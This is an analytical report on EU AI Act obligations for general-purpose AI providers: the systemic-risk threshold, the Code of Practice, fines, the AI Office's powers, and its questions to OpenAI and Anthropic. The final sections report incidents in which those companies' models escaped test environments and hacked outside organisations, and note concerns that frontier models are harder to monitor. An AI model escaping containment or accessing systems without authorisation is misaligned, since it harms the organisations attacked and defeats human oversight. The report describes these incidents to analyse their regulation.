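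Soder and Prović estimated in July 2025 that the threshold covered about 33 models, whereas the Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 providers. One developer can have several models above the threshold, so the difference between these figures is not necessarily the discrepancy that Soder and Prović consider it to be. Their underlying concern is still reasonable, because a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computation. The Commission can amend the threshold, and must do so where necessary.

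Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. A developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore can't wait until the model is finished to notify the Commission. In the notification, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt warn that safety measures alone are not enough to show this. The presumption concerns a model's capabilities, and a filter that blocks dangerous answers doesn't remove them. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the model is classified as posing systemic risk and the provider must meet the duties that follow.

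The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Another is a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

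### The extra duties

Article 55 adds four duties to those that apply to every GPAI provider:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
3. Track and document serious incidents, and report them and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay.
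4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Companies could interpret these broad terms, such as "adequate" and "state of the art", very differently. The Safety and Security chapter turns them into ten commitments, which makes it by far the most demanding part of the Code.

#### From framework to risk assessment

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it will assess and reduce risks, who is responsible, and when during development it will run lighter tests. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The signatory reviews the framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it.

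The signatory must then complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. In every case, it must consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other risks the model might pose and develops scenarios of how each could cause harm. It then tests the model, including in open-ended ways that might reveal unexpected behaviour, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

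The assessment continues after release. OpenAI, for example, has to monitor how its models behave within ChatGPT as well as on their own. Signatories also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already known to be safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. Article 55 mentions none of this, so signatories promise more specific things than the Act lists. The Code still creates no new legal obligations, as Cooley's July slides note.

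#### The decision to proceed

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, a model in a low tier might offer no more help than a textbook, while one in a higher tier might be able to guide a beginner through the difficult steps. The company adds a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or someone gets around its safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, it must restrict the model or keep it off the market, improve its safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This requirement applies to further development and internal use as well as to release.

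This procedure's weakness is that the company sets the tiers itself. Samwald and colleagues require the company to justify its tiers but don't set a maximum level of risk for all companies, so two companies could test similar models and reach different decisions. A common limit would have been hard to set while the science of evaluation was still developing. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but only if it has the expertise to recognise one.

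#### Safeguards and reporting

The safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Companies can choose from measures such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving access only to vetted users at first. They must also protect the model against theft and decide which attackers to defend against, including their own staff. This security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

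Before release, the company sets all this out in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It includes the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, so the AI Office can check the company's interpretation against what the model did. It also describes how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. Small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail.

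The last three commitments deal with responsibility within the company, serious incidents and record-keeping. Management must assign clear responsibility for systemic risk, provide enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The company must also track relevant information before anything goes wrong, because logs may be lost or overwritten by the time it notices a serious incident. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Much of this depends on employees being willing to raise concerns. Earlier drafts had their own whistleblower provisions, but the final text only refers to the EU's existing whistleblower directive. Soder and Prović point out that the directive probably doesn't protect staff in the US, where most of the largest signatories develop their models.

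## How does he judge the AI Act, and what has enforcement shown so far?

Van Eecke's published criticism concerns the AI Act as a whole. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that the European Commission had made a "fundamental error" in treating AI as a product, because AI is an evolving process. The following month he warned in Politico that companies' compliance work could go to waste if the rules changed. In August 2026, the month the Commission gained the power to enforce the GPAI rules, he called the Act "a messy piece of legislation" in Axios.

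All these remarks come from Cooley, which summarises each article in a single paragraph. Cooley's *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI* quotes only two of Van Eecke's words, and its *‘Pure Regulatory Chaos’* quotes none. The phrase "pure regulatory chaos" comes from the Politico article, and Cooley doesn't attribute it to him. The Financial Times had also quoted him in July 2025 on an open letter in which the heads of major European companies asked for a two-year pause of the Act. Cooley's *European CEOs Urge Brussels to Halt Landmark AI Act* doesn't report whether he agreed with them.

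### A product or a process

Most of the Act is indeed product law. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the US law professors Kaminski and Selbst, traces the Act's core to the EU's product-safety regime, in which a manufacturer checks a product against set requirements before selling it and the authorities mostly step in if something goes wrong. That suits a toaster, which doesn't change between the check and the sale, but an AI system can change with every update. Kaminski and Selbst also question treating AI systems as products, but their alternative is to see them as a bureaucratic process, whereas Van Eecke's point is that the technology keeps changing.

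The rules on high-risk systems provide the clearest support for his criticism. In their July 2026 post for Cooley, Van Eecke and Regenhardt explain that if a provider lawfully sold at least one "unit" of such a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling identical units without complying, as long as the design stays materially the same. This makes sense for a medical scanner but is much harder to apply to a cloud-based recruitment tool that changes every week. Van Eecke and Eastwood expected the rule to encourage companies to launch products before the deadline.

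The GPAI chapter is different because lawmakers added it later. Kaminski and Selbst point out that high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the requirements, but GPAI models don't. After release, GPAI providers must still keep their documentation up to date, and under the Code, those with systemic-risk models must keep assessing the risks while the model is in use, so on this point the "fundamental error" is hard to find in Chapter V.

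His criticism of when the rules start to apply is stronger. The duties begin when a model is placed on the market, as they would for a physical product, but a model can do harm before anyone can buy it. This mattered in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other organisations during tests.

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute defends the Act against a related charge, that regulators are always one product cycle behind. He writes that the Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use and so struggled with models that thousands of different applications share. His institute and others pointed out the gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and negotiators agreed on the GPAI rules in December 2023. Uuk helped to shape these rules, so he is partly defending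 his own work. The events he describes also took place while lawmakers could still rewrite the text freely. His point that the Code can change without an amendment to the Act is a better answer to Van Eecke.

The charge that the Act is "messy" is easier to defend. Kaminski and Selbst call the interaction between the GPAI provisions and the rest of the Act complicated. They also find it odd that two articles offer GPAI providers a presumption of conformity when nothing requires their models to undergo a conformity assessment. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, EU lawmakers conceded that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, though this concession mainly concerns high-risk systems.

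### What the Digital Omnibus changed

When Van Eecke warned in Politico about wasted work, the Digital Omnibus was still a proposal, and nobody knew whether it would pass before the high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July and delayed most of those rules by 16 months, so much of the work done by companies that had prepared early was premature rather than wasted.

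Relying on the proposal was also risky. Van Eecke and Eastwood reported in December 2025 that it would end the duty to register certain systems that their providers consider not to be high-risk. Lawmakers rejected that change and only simplified registration. The article's advice that companies plan for later deadlines but also prepare in case the rules applied sooner was therefore more useful than the remark in Politico.

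The warning never really applied to GPAI providers, because their duties had been in force since August 2025 and the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred them, as the law firm Steptoe confirms. A provider that froze its work on training-data summaries in December 2025 would have neglected an existing obligation, unless its models were old enough for the 2027 deadline. In their 2026 post for Cooley, Van Eecke and Regenhardt told companies, "Do not stand down on compliance planning", and named the GPAI rules among those already in force.

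Two of the changes that Van Eecke and Eastwood described in December do concern GPAI models. One was to remove the Commission's power to make codes of practice binding. Lawmakers kept this change, but it made little difference to the GPAI Code because the Commission had never used the power for it. The 2026 post doesn't mention the change.

The other concerns the AI Office, which the December article says would become the only supervisor of certain AI systems, "including those based on general-purpose AI models". The 2026 post specifies that the AI Office has exclusive competence only if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, but a national authority supervises a customer-service chatbot that a Belgian software firm builds on GPT-4. The December wording could easily be read as covering that chatbot too. National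 authorities also remain the lead supervisors in sectors such as law enforcement, border management and finance, so they would probably supervise a tool that Mistral built on its own model for a police force.

This shift is smaller than it may seem. According to Kaminski and Selbst, the original Act already gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems built on the provider's own model. The Omnibus made that role exclusive and extended it to corporate groups.

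The Omnibus also gives model developers a new permission, which the 2026 post describes only for AI systems. The new Article 4a lets providers of "other AI systems and models" process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, 2026). This is allowed only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. A developer that wants to test whether its language model treats ethnic groups differently now has a legal basis for using such data, but is not required to run the test.

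### How high the fines can go

The Act's best-known fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is the maximum for the practices that Article 5 bans, such as certain manipulative uses of AI. For GPAI providers, Article 101 sets a lower maximum of €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €2 billion, the difference is large:

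GPAI maximum = 3% × €2 billion = €60 million

Article 5 maximum = 7% × €2 billion = €140 million

The percentage determines the maximum GPAI fine once turnover exceeds €500 million. Below that, the maximum is a fixed €15 million, which can be severe for a small developer. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it equals 15% of turnover.

A GPAI provider can still face the higher maximum for its AI systems. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can also apply to a system with another purpose if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. If the company in the example offered such an image generator, its maximum fine for the system would be €140 million.

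### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had four main powers over GPAI providers since 2 August 2026:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
4. It can open proceedings that may end in a fine.

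The first three powers don't depend on the fourth. The Commission's procedural rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces, let it use its other powers before it opens proceedings. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding.

Under the Act's strict evaluation rules, the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and this access can go beyond what the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the provider could see which dangerous abilities the evaluators were testing for and adjust the model in response. When the Commission judges whether an outside expert is independent, it must consider any contract the expert had with that provider or another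 one during at least the twelve months before the evaluation.

A provider facing a fine receives the preliminary findings, has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct was continuous, that period starts on the day the conduct ended.

It is less certain whether the AI Office has enough people to use these powers. Uuk put its staff at more than 125 in July 2026, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office with a new enforcement team. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office on topics such as systemic risk and evaluation methods, according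 to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

Even so, 36 people is not many for a field in which more than 20 companies have signed the Code and several large developers have not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to get better at checking those claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

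### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first major test came from two incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 31 July, two days before it could enforce anything, the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to the Reuters journalist Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

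The first formal requests for information followed in late August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report after the company's agents took over a German website, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

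The Commission's tone also sharpened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since most of the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, but he was right that the powers were available for GPAI models.

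In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

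On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. As of 6 December, it had opened none. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Under the procedural rules, it can send such requests before opening any proceedings, though some headlines had described them as an investigation.

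If the Commission opens a case, it will have to deal with the exemption for research. Lawyers told Euronews that the exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives that argument some support, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Much may also depend on which models were involved, because the exemption in the definition of a GPAI model ends when a model goes on the market. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face was the company's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already offering that version in the EU, it would be harder to call the model a research prototype.

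### Did signing the Code help?

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole Code and had to answer formal questions within three months of the start of enforcement. This is consistent with Van Eecke's view, since he said only that following the Code could show good faith and "potentially" reduce the risk of enforcement or penalties. Companies whose models hack other organisations would attract a regulator's attention whether or not they had signed. A fair test would compare them with a company that had a similar incident but had not signed, but the Commission hasn't published the names of the companies that received its August requests.

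The cases show that cooperation has limits. Voluntarily handing over documents is a good example of the good faith Van Eecke had in mind, but the AI Office still sent formal requests when it found the documents inadequate.

They also suggest that the Code influences what the AI Office asks. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said in October that the Office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Code's commitments include outside evaluators, which Article 55 doesn't mention, and a signatory has to explain any departure from those commitments. The Code also covers the internal use of models, so OpenAI and Anthropic may find it awkward to argue that their tests were outside the AI Office's remit, even though breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine.

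The Commission has not yet fined any GPAI provider, so it is still unknown whether signing the Code lowers a fine. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, Article 101 will require it to take the company's commitments under the Code into account, but it could still give the company little credit for commitments it broke.
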